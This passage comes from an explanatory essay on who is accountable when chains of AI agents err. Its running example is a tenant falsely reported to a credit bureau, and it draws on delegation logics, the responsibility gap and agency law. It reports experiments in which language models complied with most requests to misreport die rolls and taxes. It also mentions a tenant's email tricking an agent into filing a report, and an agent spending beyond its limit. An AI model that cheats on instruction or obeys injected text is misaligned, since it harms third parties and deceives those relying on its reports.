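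That would still fall short of what the claim requires, because Mara never approved C or the report on Tom. She approved a type of action and let A choose its helpers, so no signature can prove that she approved either one. A system could ask her to approve each new agent, and Liu and colleagues recommend such approval for new delegates, risky operations and handovers between companies. To prove that she authorized this particular report, the system would have had to show her the report first.

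The claim about deployed systems still appears right. Surapani and colleagues describe the agreement among proposals for long chains as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus. Kühlewind and Birkholz revised their IETF draft, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026), in September, but it too remains an individual submission. The IETF had declined a request for a meeting on agent audit trails in July.

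Systems closer to everyday use solve smaller problems. Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block uses standard credentials to identify running programs, but identifying C would not show who sent it. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Google payment protocol that ties a user's signed permission to the contents of a transaction, and a Visa protocol that identifies agents to merchants. Both could help settle a dispute over a purchase, but as described there, neither proves a series of handovers.

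### The privacy cost of complete logs

A log that could explain Tom's case would contain the names, addresses and debts of two people, because the mistake is visible only when someone compares them. The agency would keep the details of Tom's namesake, who has only fallen behind with his rent, for as long as anyone might complain. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that complete logs can conflict with data protection rules that require organisations to keep as little personal data as possible, but they don't offer a worked-out solution.

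Records that travel with a token spread information further. Liu and colleagues warn that the records in their draft can reveal Mara's identity, and details of what she saw when she gave consent, to every later company in the chain. The list of agents also reveals which companies work together, and they may want to keep that from competitors. Liu and colleagues recommend pseudonyms where possible, but an investigator then needs somebody who can match them to real names.

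Hashes help because a company can keep a fingerprint of a record without keeping the record. But if the agency deletes the original, the hash proves only that some text existed. A hash can also expose the contents of a short record, since anyone who guesses the exact wording can check the guess against the hash.

A more ambitious option is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* explores applying these proofs to requests, so that the bureau could confirm that C's report met the agency's policy without seeing confidential details. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the timing of such checks, and who asked for them, would still reveal a lot about a company's agents. Investigators need to connect events across agents and over time, but privacy often depends on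 preventing this. Otsuka and colleagues know of no framework that meets both needs.

The agency could encrypt its full records, open them only after a complaint, and delete them after a fixed period. Choosing that period is hard, because Tom may not learn about the entry until a lender refuses him a loan many months later.

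## Whether anyone remains answerable, and how organisations settle it

Even if complete records prove that B confused Tom with his namesake, Tom will still want a person or a company to admit the mistake and put it right. But some philosophers argue that nobody deserves the blame in cases like his.

### The responsibility gap

The argument comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). With ordinary machines, whoever has control is responsible. A manufacturer specifies what a device will do, and anyone who uses it as specified takes over both control and responsibility. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is at fault, but the manufacturer is at fault if the candle explodes.

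Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, at considerable cost. The manufacturer did not program that behaviour and could not have predicted it. The lift learns by trial and error, so making mistakes is part of how it works, however good its engineers are.

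Applied to Tom, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People deserve blame for an act only if they controlled it and could have foreseen it.
2. No person in the chain controlled or foresaw the report on Tom.
3. AI agents cannot bear blame.
4. So nobody deserves blame for the report on Tom.

Matthias focuses on the people and leaves the premise about AI agents mostly implicit. Matthias was also writing about machines that keep learning while they work, which most language models do not do. But the worry still applies to language models, because nobody can tell from a model's internal numbers what it will do with a ledger that lists two tenants with the same name.

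Matthias accepts that sometimes nobody is responsible. If a remotely controlled vehicle on Mars falls into a hole during a sandstorm, we don't blame the technician, and society bears the loss. But such cases will multiply as learning machines take on more work, and Matthias thinks giving up the machines is unrealistic.

### How wide the gap is

The premise about control and foresight is plausible, but it doesn't specify how precise the foresight has to be. If one in 200 of B's records is wrong and the agents file 40 reports a week, the agency should expect about ten wrong reports a year, though it could not have known that Tom's would be among them. Matthias dismisses this kind of knowledge in a footnote, arguing that a statistic about lifts is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't help to settle responsibility. That seems too quick, because we blame drivers who speed past a school even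 though they can't know which child they might hit.

The claim that nobody controlled or foresaw the report leaves out people's earlier decisions to let B identify debtors by name, to deny C access to the ledger, and to file reports without a second identifier. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that what looks like a system's decision comes from objectives, permissions and limits that people chose. They think the word "autonomous" helps to hide this. Engineers use it for a system that runs without step-by-step direction, while philosophers who follow Kant use it for a being that can live by principles it has reflected on and endorsed.

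Matthias partly concedes the point. A manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual fails to warn of the dangers, although there may have been no safer system to sell. The letting agency did have a safer option, because comparing addresses takes almost no effort.

But the decision to delegate won't always be at fault. Suppose the agency had compared addresses and tested its agents on thousands of old cases, and B still went wrong in a way nobody had seen before. Then nobody was careless, and it would be unjust to blame someone just to have someone to blame.

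The premise that AI agents cannot bear blame looks safe for now. One might object that blame is partly meant to change behaviour, and that people can rewrite B's instructions or, in the kind of market that Tomašev and colleagues envisage, lower its reputation score so that it gets less work. But these measures are closer to repairing a machine than to blaming a person. Any loss of income falls on B's owner, and Tom gets no meaningful apology.

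Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion concerns only blame. Matthias begins with two senses of responsibility. A responsible person should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs, or is a fair target for reactions such as resentment and praise. The argument mainly concerns the second sense. A duty to explain and correct can come with a post, like that of Hart's sea captain. The head of the agency can owe Tom an explanation and a corrected entry at the bureau without having done anything wrong, because the agency chose to report on its tenants. So even in the few unlucky cases where nobody may be to blame, someone is still answerable unless nobody was assigned that duty.

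### Many hands and moral crumple zones

Finding a responsible person can also be hard when no machine is involved. Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), calls this the problem of many hands. Because many officials contribute to a government's decisions in many ways, it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible.

Tom's case involves many hands. Suppose that one person at the agency bought the agents, another set up the ledger so that staff search it by name, and Mara approved the grant. An engineer at the outside company decided that C did not need to ask for a second identifier. None of these choices would have harmed Tom without the others. Matthias's responsibility gap arises because nobody has enough control, whereas here several people each had a little. A more predictable model would narrow that gap, but the harm would still depend on the choices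 of several people.

Thompson would judge each person by what they caused and what they willed, which includes what they knew. By this standard, the engineer is more to blame than Mara if the engineer knew that C couldn't see the ledger. Thompson rejects the two usual answers, holding the person at the top responsible or holding the whole organisation responsible, because both distort the idea of responsibility. At the agency, the first might mean blaming a director who had never heard of B, and the second blaming a receptionist.

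An organisation may instead blame whoever is easiest to find. In 2019 Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Tomašev and colleagues warn against putting human experts into chains of delegation just to absorb liability when the experts have no meaningful control over the outcome.

Mara is in danger of becoming one. Better records could increase the danger. Security engineers design credentials so that every action leads back to a person, and in this chain that person is Mara. The colleague who bought the agents and the engineer who dropped the second identifier granted no authority, so they don't appear in the chain of grants. Medsker and Virmani see a similar risk for workers lower down. They argue that systems sold as autonomous typically depend on the hidden work of data annotators, content moderators and junior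 operators, and that the myth of autonomy exposes these workers to liability.

### Vague instructions and dishonest results

People sometimes have a reason to avoid knowing what an agent will do, because a vague instruction can produce a profitable but dishonest result without anyone asking for it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in 13 experiments (*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, *Nature*, 2025).

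In one experiment, 597 people saw the results of ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for every point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. One group reported its own rolls. The others had a program report for them, which they instructed by writing a rule for each possible roll, choosing example data to train it, or setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

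| Who reported, and how people instructed the program | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| Program, with explicit rules | about 75% |
| Program, with example data | about 50% |
| Program, with a goal set on a dial | about 15% |

In a second experiment with 801 people, those offered a program could choose whether to use it. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the table.

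These results depend on how people give instructions, and don't show that people ask for more cheating from machines than from other people. To test whether they do, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for humans and those for machines. In a later experiment, people had to declare earnings subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. They intended machines to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents 85.0%, a small but statistically significant gap.

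Human and AI agents differed much more in how often they complied. Another 975 people were offered money to follow the die-roll instructions, and many refused to cheat. Across the die-roll and tax tasks, human agents complied with roughly 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating. Four language models complied with about 95% of such requests in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. Warnings helped, and the most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of each user's message. However, someone would have to write such a ban for every task, which is hard to do on a large scale.

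The stakes were a few cents, each experiment had only one handover, and the models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. Current models may refuse more often. The results about people depend less on the model, and they are directly relevant to the responsibility gap. A manager who would never write "report tenants who may owe nothing" might be willing to set a dial to "recover as much rent as possible". If A then reported tenants on weak evidence, the manager could truthfully say that nobody had foreseen it, but this would be a poor excuse, because the manager chose a way of giving instructions that made it hard to foresee.

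Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding such interfaces and always letting people do the task themselves. After trying both delegating the task and doing it themselves, 74% of participants in the die-roll and tax experiments said they would prefer to do it themselves in future.

### Passing on a right and passing on a duty

An organisation can prevent many of these disputes by deciding in advance who holds each duty. Schaad and Moffett, in *A Framework for Organisational Control Principles* (2002), treat rights and duties differently. A delegator may keep a right after passing it on, so Mara can still file reports herself after she has authorised A. But a delegator who passes on a duty must give it up, so that it is always clear who holds it. If Mara and A both had to file the same report, each might leave it to the other. The delegator then has a new duty to review whether the delegate did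 the work.

Not everyone imposes this duty. In the policy language of *The Why and How of Delegations in Distributed Security Systems*, a delegator who passes on a duty receives a "dispensation", a waiver of that duty. Suppose John asks Marty for a report and allows the job to be passed on. If Marty gives it to Amy, then Amy owes John the report and Marty no longer does. John can hardly complain, since he gave permission, but Tom never agreed that the agency could leave its duty of accuracy to C. In the logics of responsibility, by contrast, a delegator stays responsible for whatever the delegate achieves. Schaad and Moffett's rule is more useful to an organisation, because it gives Mara something definite to do.

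A review needs evidence, such as a log or a finished document. Nobody may delegate a duty until the organisation has defined this evidence. Since a review is itself a duty, Mara could pass it to an assistant, but then she would have to review the assistant's review. The chain has to end with a person or body that owes no further evidence, such as a board of directors.

In *An Extended Analysis of Delegating Obligations* (2004), Schaad called the original model too simplistic because it didn't explain how people in the same role share a duty. The revised version separates general duties, such as "clerks process orders", from specific ones, such as processing the order that arrived this morning. Several people can share a general duty, but exactly one party holds each specific duty. Anyone who hands over a general duty takes on a continuing duty to supervise. In Schaad's example, a manager,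 Jon, passes the processing of shipments to two new employees, and might then have to check every dispatch 48 hours after the order.

Mara handed over a week's reporting, so she is in Jon's position and should supervise all of it. Under Schaad's rule, the agency's arrangements also had a gap, because A, B and C all had permission to report tenants in arrears but nobody had the specific duty to confirm that Tom was in arrears.

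One party can also do the work while another is liable for it. In Ben Ghorbel-Talbi, Cuppens and colleagues' *Delegation of Obligations and Responsibility* (2011), a delegator may share the work or hand it over completely, and may separately keep, share or forward the liability. For example, a conference reviewer who passes a paper to a colleague can hand over the work and keep the liability. If the review is late, the organiser complains to the reviewer, who complains to the colleague.

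The letting agency would have the same choices when it passes reporting to the outside company:

| The agency's liability | Who is liable to Tom | Who is liable to the agency |
|---|---|---|
| kept | the agency | the outside company |
| shared | the agency and the outside company | the outside company |
| forwarded | the outside company | the outside company |

These choices soon separate those who must do the work from those who are liable. In a worked example with a chain of five parties below the one owed the duty, three must do the work and two are liable to the party owed the duty, with only one in both groups. To keep delegators from escaping responsibility too easily, Ben Ghorbel-Talbi and colleagues let the contract, order or law that creates a duty also restrict how it may be delegated. A rule could allow the agency to subcontract its reporting but require it to remain liable to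 tenants.

In the model, one party can also be "accountable for" another, as parents often are for their children. If the agency were accountable for A and B, it would be liable whenever either of them otherwise would be. But this relation has to exist before the harm occurs, and somebody has to decide which company is accountable for which agent.

### Liability firebreaks

Tomašev and colleagues think it is unreasonable to expect a user like Mara to audit agents several handovers away. They propose liability firebreaks, points fixed by contract where an agent must either accept all liability for what happens further down the chain or ask the user for fresh authority. They want stricter firebreaks before irreversible actions, such as a financial trade, than before reversible ones, such as a draft email. A credit report falls in between, because the bureau can delete an entry but can't undo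 a lender's refusal.

Where the firebreak sits matters a great deal for Tom. If C accepted liability for everything below it, Tom would gain nothing, because B made the mistake further up. A firebreak at A would cover both B's confusion and C's filing. But the agency runs A, so accepting liability there would only move the risk from Mara to her employer. That would still be worth doing, because it would keep her from becoming a crumple zone.

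An agent has no assets, so its acceptance means little unless the contract names a person or company behind it with enough money or insurance to pay. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a delegate put up a stake before starting and forfeit it if an adjudicator finds that the delegate failed. Suppose every wrong report costs a tenant €6,000, as it did Tom. To cover the worst case, in which every report is wrong, C would need a stake of €60,000 for its ten reports, and A would need €240,000 for 40. If one report in 200 is wrong, the expected loss is far smaller, at €30 a report or €1,200 for all 40.

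Insurance therefore looks more practical than a stake for each agent. But an insurer would charge more than the expected loss, because one fault in B could spoil all 40 reports at once. It would also want evidence that the error rate is one in 200.

The stake would do little to help Tom. Under the proposal, a task counts as successful unless the delegator challenges it within a set period and puts up a matching sum. C's delegator is B, which had no reason to challenge a report that matched its own record. Tom is not a party to the contract and may hear of the entry months later. By then the mistake could lower the agent's reputation score, but nobody would forfeit money. The proposal also calls for insurance to protect people who take part in these markets, but it probably would not cover a tenant whose name only appears in a ledger.

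### Who checks what at the letting agency

Schaad and Moffett's rules would give the agency a list of duties, each with a holder, a reviewer and agreed evidence. The table shows one possible list, with two choices of evidence for B's work.

| Duty | Holder | Reviewer | Evidence | Does the review catch Tom's report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| choose whom to report | B | A | B's list of names | no |
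| choose whom to report | B | A | address and ledger row for each debt | yes, if A compares them |
| file the reports | C | B | the bureau's receipts | no, because they match B's record |
| run the week's reporting | A | Mara | totals and dates | no |
| supervise the agents | Mara | the director | complaints and corrections | only after the harm |

The agency could have had a reviewer at every level and still reported Tom. The choice of evidence mattered more than the number of reviewers, because nobody can tell two people with the same name apart from a list of names. A might also repeat B's mistake if both run on the same model, so a simple program that compares addresses would be a better reviewer. The outside company needs somebody to review C on its behalf, since B can check only that C filed what it was sent.

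Tomašev and colleagues propose something similar for long chains. B would monitor C and sign a summary of its performance, and A would check B's ability to monitor C rather than check C directly. This saves a lot of work, but in this case B would have signed a statement that C had filed the report correctly, and the error would have passed up the chain with that statement attached.

Schaad and Moffett generally prefer to tolerate some violations and catch them in later reviews, because controls strict enough to prevent every violation can obstruct the business. This is sensible for rent reminders, where an apology repairs most of the damage, but a lender may see a credit report entry before the reviewer does. The agency could have B select tenants on Wednesday and C file the reports on Friday, leaving Thursday for review.

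### When approval becomes a formality

Mara could approve every report herself. At five minutes each, 40 reports a week would take her three hours and 20 minutes, which is manageable. But if the agents also asked her about every reminder and handover, she might receive 400 requests a week, which would take more than 33 hours at the same rate. She would soon start approving them without reading them. Tomašev and colleagues compare this to alarm fatigue, in which people who hear too many alarms stop reacting to them.

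Even 40 requests a week may be too many. If one report in 200 is wrong, Mara will see a wrong one about every five weeks, after a long run of correct ones. Careful checking also uses up the time the agents were supposed to save. Matthias makes this point about a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a specialist. If a specialist were available to check every result, nobody would need the program.

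The agency would do better to ask Mara less often and show her more each time. Tomašev and colleagues suggest letting routine work through and demanding more effort, such as a written justification, when the case is uncertain. The agency could send her only the cases of tenants who share a name, have paid recently or dispute the debt. If a request shows both ledger rows and asks which man owes the money, she can hardly answer without reading it, whereas a request to approve ten reports is easy to click through.

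Approval is a formality if the approver lacks the information, time or power to refuse. The agency could test for this by adding a few records it knows are wrong to Mara's queue and counting how many she rejects. If she approves them all, her signature does not protect the tenants and mainly gives the agency someone to blame. She may also lose the ability to spot mistakes if she no longer works with the ledger. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest occasionally giving people work that an agent could do, to keep them in practice.

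There seems to be little public data from 2026 on how firms assign human owners to their agents. Organisations that run their agents on shared keys would struggle to link an action to one agent, let alone to that agent's owner. Medsker and Virmani believe that agents' ability to act has outpaced the means of attributing responsibility and repairing harm, partly because agents act faster than people can intervene. Naming an owner in a register would be a start, but it would help Tom only if that owner could stop the agents, get the entry about Tom corrected and commit the agency to a remedy.

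## Agency law and the agents of agents

A company can name an owner for every AI agent it runs, but that doesn't settle whether the law treats an agent's act as the company's own. Courts have long decided this question for human agents and the people those agents appoint. US courts often turn to the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a nonbinding summary of case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains most of the rules that matter for Tom.

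Under agency law, agency arises when one person, the legal principal, shows that they want another person to act on their behalf and under their control, and the other person agrees.

### Tom's case with four people

Suppose A and B are clerks at the letting agency and C is a clerk at the outside company. The legal principal is the letting agency, not Mara, who is an employee herself. Mara, A and B are all agents of the letting agency, even though Mara gave A the work and A gave part of it to B. If the outside company agreed to file reports under the letting agency's control, it is an agent too, and C is a legal subagent.

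Section 3.15 defines a subagent as a person whom an agent appoints to do work that the agent agreed to do for the legal principal. The appointing agent is responsible to the legal principal for the subagent's conduct. If C had typed the wrong name, the outside company would have been responsible to the letting agency. But B made the mistake, and B works for the letting agency, so section 3.15 gives the agency no claim against anyone. If A had been an independent debt-collection firm that appointed B, A would have been responsible for B's mistake. The grants of authority could be identical in both cases, so they don't show who is responsible to whom.

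An agent has actual authority if, when acting, it reasonably believes from what the legal principal has said or done that the principal wants the act. An agent can therefore have actual authority and still be wrong about the facts. B could see two addresses in the ledger and probably had no reasonable basis for choosing Tom. C couldn't see the ledger and received a record that looked complete. C therefore arguably had actual authority to report Tom, who owed nothing, although B, which sent the record, did not. Under attenuation, authority can never grow from one hop to the next, so C could not have authority that B lacked.

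Apparent authority protects outsiders who deal with an agent. It exists when an outsider reasonably believes that someone has authority and that belief is traceable to something the legal principal said or did. If the letting agency had told the bureau that the outside company files reports on its behalf, the bureau could treat C's report as the letting agency's own.

The rule that helps Tom most is that an employer is liable for torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) that an employee commits within the scope of employment, even if the employer did nothing wrong. B was acting within that scope because it was doing assigned work, though badly. If B's carelessness was a tort against Tom, the letting agency must pay. The agency would probably not be liable in this way for the outside company. Gabison and Xian (2025) explain in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*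 that hiring a contractor does not trigger this kind of liability, and that courts look at the contract and the degree of control to decide who counts as a contractor.

A legal principal can also adopt an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. According to DeMott's *Ratification*, the act then binds the principal as if the agent had actual authority at the time. The logics of authority have no counterpart, because the bureau's proof uses only the premises available when the request arrives. Ratification requires knowledge. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.7 Ratification*, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" by someone who knows all the relevant events. If Tom proved that he owed nothing and the director still told the bureau to keep the entry, the director's decision would probably qualify as ratification.

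In a long chain, the people at the top often know too little to ratify anything. *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third of Agency* (American Law Institute, 2018) reports a case in which AC Referral sent an unlawful text-message advertisement. The plaintiff sued three lenders and two marketing companies, arguing that they had ratified it. Four of them could not have ratified it, because AC Referral was not their agent and had not claimed to be. The fifth did have an agency relationship with AC Referral, but it had not ratified the message because it didn't know about the violation and had no information that would have led a reasonable person to investigate.

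### What changes when the agents are software

Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on agency law, states that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it acts as an intermediary. The Restatement's commentary calls programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". An agent must be a person, meaning an individual or organisation that can hold rights and owe obligations. A program can do neither, and it cannot consent to the relationship. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) adds that agency law controls agents partly through the threat of lawsuits and lost pay, which software doesn't understand as a person would.

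If A, B and C are programs, each rule therefore works differently.

| Rule | A, B and C are people | A, B and C are AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Actual authority | depends on what B and C reasonably believed | depends on what people at the two companies did and believed |
| Apparent authority | the bureau may rely on what the letting agency said about C | the bureau may rely on what it said about the outside company |
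| Ratification | the letting agency can adopt C's act | the letting agency can adopt the outside company's act |
| Employer's liability | covers B's carelessness | has no careless employee to start from |
| Legal subagents | C is one | none among the programs |

The three hops reduce to one relationship between two companies. The logics of responsibility gave a similar result when only people and organisations counted as parties.

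The change in employer's liability could leave Tom worse off. If B were human, Tom would have to prove only that B was careless, but if B is a program, he may have to show that somebody was careless in choosing, configuring or supervising it, or find a rule that doesn't require fault. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, cites the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not lower anyone's duty of care. Kolt also quotes a warning that if agency law is applied naively, so that liability depends on control, a company could reduce its liability by controlling its software less.

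### Contracts that no person read

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, covers contracts made by automated systems. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that acts without a person reviewing each step. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody was aware of what they did or the resulting terms. The official commentary describes an electronic agent as a tool, despite its name, and treats the person who uses it as responsible for the results. So if B hired the outside company automatically, the letting agency couldn't escape the contract merely because no employee had read it.

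Treating software as a tool can bind a company to a contract that agency law would not. Suppose Mara allows B to spend €200 on filing, and B agrees to pay €20,000. If B were a person, the contract would bind the letting agency only if B had actual or apparent authority, or if the letting agency ratified it. If B is a tool, the offer looks like the letting agency's own, and to escape the contract it would probably have to argue that the contract was a mistake.

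The Act covers only a narrow question about how contracts form. It doesn't determine which unexpected terms a company must honour, and it doesn't help Tom, who made no contract with anyone in the chain.

### What courts have decided

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada's chatbot had told a bereaved passenger that he could apply for a reduced fare after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it could not be liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives", and that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The argument would have been weak even if a human agent had given the information, since companies are often liable for what their representatives tell customers. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and ordered Air Canada to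 pay about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

*Moffatt* supports the view that a company can't blame its software, but it is a small-claims tribunal's decision about one program with no handovers. The passenger in that case also relied on what the chatbot told him, whereas Tom didn't know the agents existed and relied on nothing.

Courts can apply legal ideas about a person's state of mind to software by looking at its programmer. In Singapore's *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), programs traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price, and the trading platform, Quoine, cancelled the trades. The Court of Appeal held that Quoine had no right to cancel them. The majority looked at what the programmer knew and intended when writing the program. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that this approach becomes more of a fiction as software departs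 from what its operator contemplated. No line of B's code decides which of two tenants to report, so a court would learn little by asking what B's programmer had in mind.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California ruled in July 2024 that a job applicant could pursue a claim against Workday, a software company whose tools screen applications, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. The alleged agent was the company, not its program, and a court could treat the company that runs C the same way.

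The most prominent recent ruling is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, which the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit decided on 4 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls it the first federal appeals ruling on how federal laws, such as the one against unauthorised access to computers, apply to AI agents. Perplexity's browser assistant shops on Amazon for its users. Amazon had withdrawn permission for this, and a lower court had ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant away. The appeals court lifted the order, reasoning that it is the user who "accesses" Amazon, with the assistant's help.

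Wu (2026) explains in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that the court relied on the assistant working through the browser on the user's own computer. The court left open whether a provider's control over an agent could count as access in other circumstances. C's position is less clear because it runs on the outside company's systems. Wu would ask whose errand the agent was running. C is on the letting agency's errand when it files a report for the agency, but if it also keeps the tenants' data to build a credit-scoring product for the outside company, it has started an errand for that company.

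None of these rulings decides whether a company must honour a bargain that its AI agent made against instructions. In an investor filing dated 2 November 2026, quoted by Blycha and colleagues, Anthropic called it "unclear whether, and under what circumstances" an agent's actions could legally bind its user or the company deploying it.

### Whether to give AI agents a legal status

Kolt uses agency law to identify problems with AI agents, but does not propose applying it to them directly. Agents have information that their users don't, receive vague instructions, may serve somebody else's interests, and appoint further agents. For example, should a sub-agent report its doubts only to the agent that appointed it, or also to the person at the top? If C had questioned the record and told only B, Mara would not have heard about it.

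Kolt thinks the usual legal remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may work badly for AI agents, which act too quickly for people to follow and don't respond to penalties as people do. Kolt suggests allocating liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. In Tom's case, the letting agency, which could have required B to compare addresses, probably meets both criteria. But the criteria can conflict, since a large AI developer might be best able to pay for a mistake that only a small letting agency could have prevented.

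Desai and Riedl would keep treating AI agents as tools and use agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent. They rely heavily on APIs, the interfaces through which programs send requests to one another. An agent can buy only what a seller's interface lets it buy, and online commerce already has ways to check identities and payments. They also want developers to train agents to follow something like a human agent's duty of loyalty, and to make the agents' actions easier to understand and reverse. They think these measures will do more than Kolt's broad principles.

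This is persuasive for shopping, where the buyer and the seller can both refuse a transaction. It is less persuasive in Tom's case, because he was not a party to the exchange between C and the bureau. The bureau's interface worked as intended and accepted a well-formed report about the wrong man. An agent perfectly loyal to the letting agency could have made the same mistake.

Samir Chopra and Laurence White go further in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), which Kolt calls the most comprehensive treatment of the subject. They argue that the law could treat some programs as legal agents of the companies that operate them, without first making the programs legal persons. Courts could then apply the rules on authority to the €20,000 contract. The contract would bind the letting agency if the agency had led the seller to believe that B had no spending limit, but not if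 the seller knew that B could spend only €200.

The requirement of consent is an obvious obstacle to treating programs as legal agents, though legislators could remove it. A harder problem is that programs have no money. A human agent who wrongly claims to have authority can owe damages to an outsider who relied on the claim, but a program couldn't pay them. If a program exceeded its authority, the outsider would bear a loss that the operator would probably bear if the program were treated as a tool. Companies could also use a program's legal status to distance themselves from its mistakes, as Air Canada tried to do with a chatbot that had no such status.

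Software could also act through an existing kind of legal entity, such as a company. Powell distinguishes this indirect route, which uses "algorithmic entities", from direct recognition of personhood. Blycha and colleagues cite one scholar who argues that company law already allows a program to effectively direct a company, and another who warns that such entities could escape effective regulation. If B belonged to a company with no assets, Tom would be worse off than he is with a letting agency that can pay.

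### Matching the logics to the law

Four ideas from the logics and token systems have close legal relatives.

| Formal notion | Nearest legal notion | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Q speaks for P | actual authority | Q's statement or act counts as P's |
| valid token | apparent authority | an outsider may rely on what it can see |
| scope of a token | scope of employment | a boundary around what the delegate does |
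| delegation depth | power to appoint a legal subagent | a limit on passing work on |

Actual authority depends on an agent's reasonable judgment, which the "speaks for" relation doesn't account for. In an example from Desai and Riedl, an assistant has to get an urgent document to a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning, with no instructions on how to send it. The assistant probably has implied authority to choose a $150 courier over services that cost $100 and $75. A formal grant would have to list the permitted couriers or set a price limit.

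A human agent's actual authority also ends differently from authority in Ibrahim and Li's central graph. The human agent's authority ends when the agent should reasonably conclude that the legal principal no longer wants the act, even if nobody has withdrawn it. If the principal withdraws it, the withdrawal takes effect only once the agent has notice. In the graph, deleting Mara's link to A takes effect at the next check, whether or not A knows. A change of circumstances has no effect unless somebody updates the graph.

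Apparent authority depends on what the legal principal led an outsider to believe, whereas a valid token shows only that a credential passes certain checks. Suppose the letting agency's website lists the outside company as its reporting partner, although the agency has never given the company any authority or a token. A report from the company may still bind the agency if the bureau reasonably relied on the website. If a thief instead presents C's valid token, apparent authority is doubtful because the agency never suggested that the thief could act for it. The agency might still be liable under a separate rule, estoppel, if its carelessness led someone to rely on the thief.

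The scope of employment can be wider or narrower than the scope of a token. If a human C files an eleventh report, C has broken the limit of ten but is still doing the job. If that report is a tort, the outside company can't escape liability by pointing to the limit. If a human B reports a former partner out of spite, knowing that the partner owes nothing, the report may satisfy the token's limits on the kind of action, the number and the date, but B isn't serving any purpose of the employer. Under the Restatement, such conduct is outside the scope of employment.

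This test is hard to apply to an AI agent because it depends on what the employee intended. If a tenant's email tricks B into reporting a neighbour, B has no purpose of its own for a court to examine. The result would depend on whether the court asked what B was deployed to do or whose text it followed.

The law on appointing subagents is based on the legal principal's consent rather than on delegation depth, the number of steps in the chain. Kolt describes a general rule that an agent may not appoint a subagent, with two exceptions. The agent may do so if the agent reasonably believes, from something the principal said or did, that the principal consents. The agent may also do so in an emergency, when the agent can't reach the principal and must act to protect the principal's interests. A depth limit of 1 would prevent the appointment even in such an emergency. Section 3.15 also allows an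 agent to appoint a subagent based on apparent authority, so an appointment can be effective even if the principal had privately forbidden it.

A depth limit also doesn't settle who is responsible for the new delegate. Under Section 3.15, the appointing agent is responsible to the legal principal, much as a delegator in Norman and Reed's logic remains responsible for what the delegate achieves. A program can't bear that responsibility, so when B brings in C, the letting agency has to rely on its contract with the outside company.

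### A register of AI agents

Blycha and colleagues want a public body to keep a legal register of AI agents. Their proposal of November 2026, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, would link every registered agent to a legal person who is responsible for it. Contracts and mandates attached to each entry would state the agent's authority both in ordinary legal language and as rules that a program can apply. Separate software would check each act the rules govern before it happens, and would allow it, refuse it or pass the decision on. The agent would carry proof of its authority when it dealt with other companies, and withdrawal of that authority would also apply to the agents it had created.

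Under this scheme, B's entry would lead to the letting agency and C's to the outside company. If B created a new sub-agent, somebody would have to register it as a "child" of B, with permissions no wider than B's, before it acted. C already exists, so it would keep its own entry and receive a delegated credential from B. The bureau could check the credential and the entry, and refuse an agent without them.

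There is some demand for such a system. Blycha and colleagues report that banks have begun to block outside AI agents from customer accounts. A former head of AI at Morgan Stanley explained that there are no agreed standards for verifying an agent, establishing what the customer authorised, or deciding who is liable.

But registration alone would not have stopped the report on Tom, because B's record listed him as in arrears. The software would have refused the report only if a rule required fresh proof from the ledger, and Mara could already demand that proof with a macaroon. Registration might help Tom identify the companies involved, but the public record would leave out names, so someone with access to the full record would presumably have to disclose them.

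Blycha and colleagues also do not examine the most important question for apparent authority, which is whether presenting a credential counts as a statement by the legal principal, including when the credential misstates what the principal granted. A court might hold a company to the wider authority in the credential, to the narrower authority it actually gave, or to whatever the outsider could reasonably infer. Blycha and colleagues list liability under the ordinary common law and participants who stay outside the system among the limits of their design. An unregistered copy of an agent could keep working wherever nobody checked the register.

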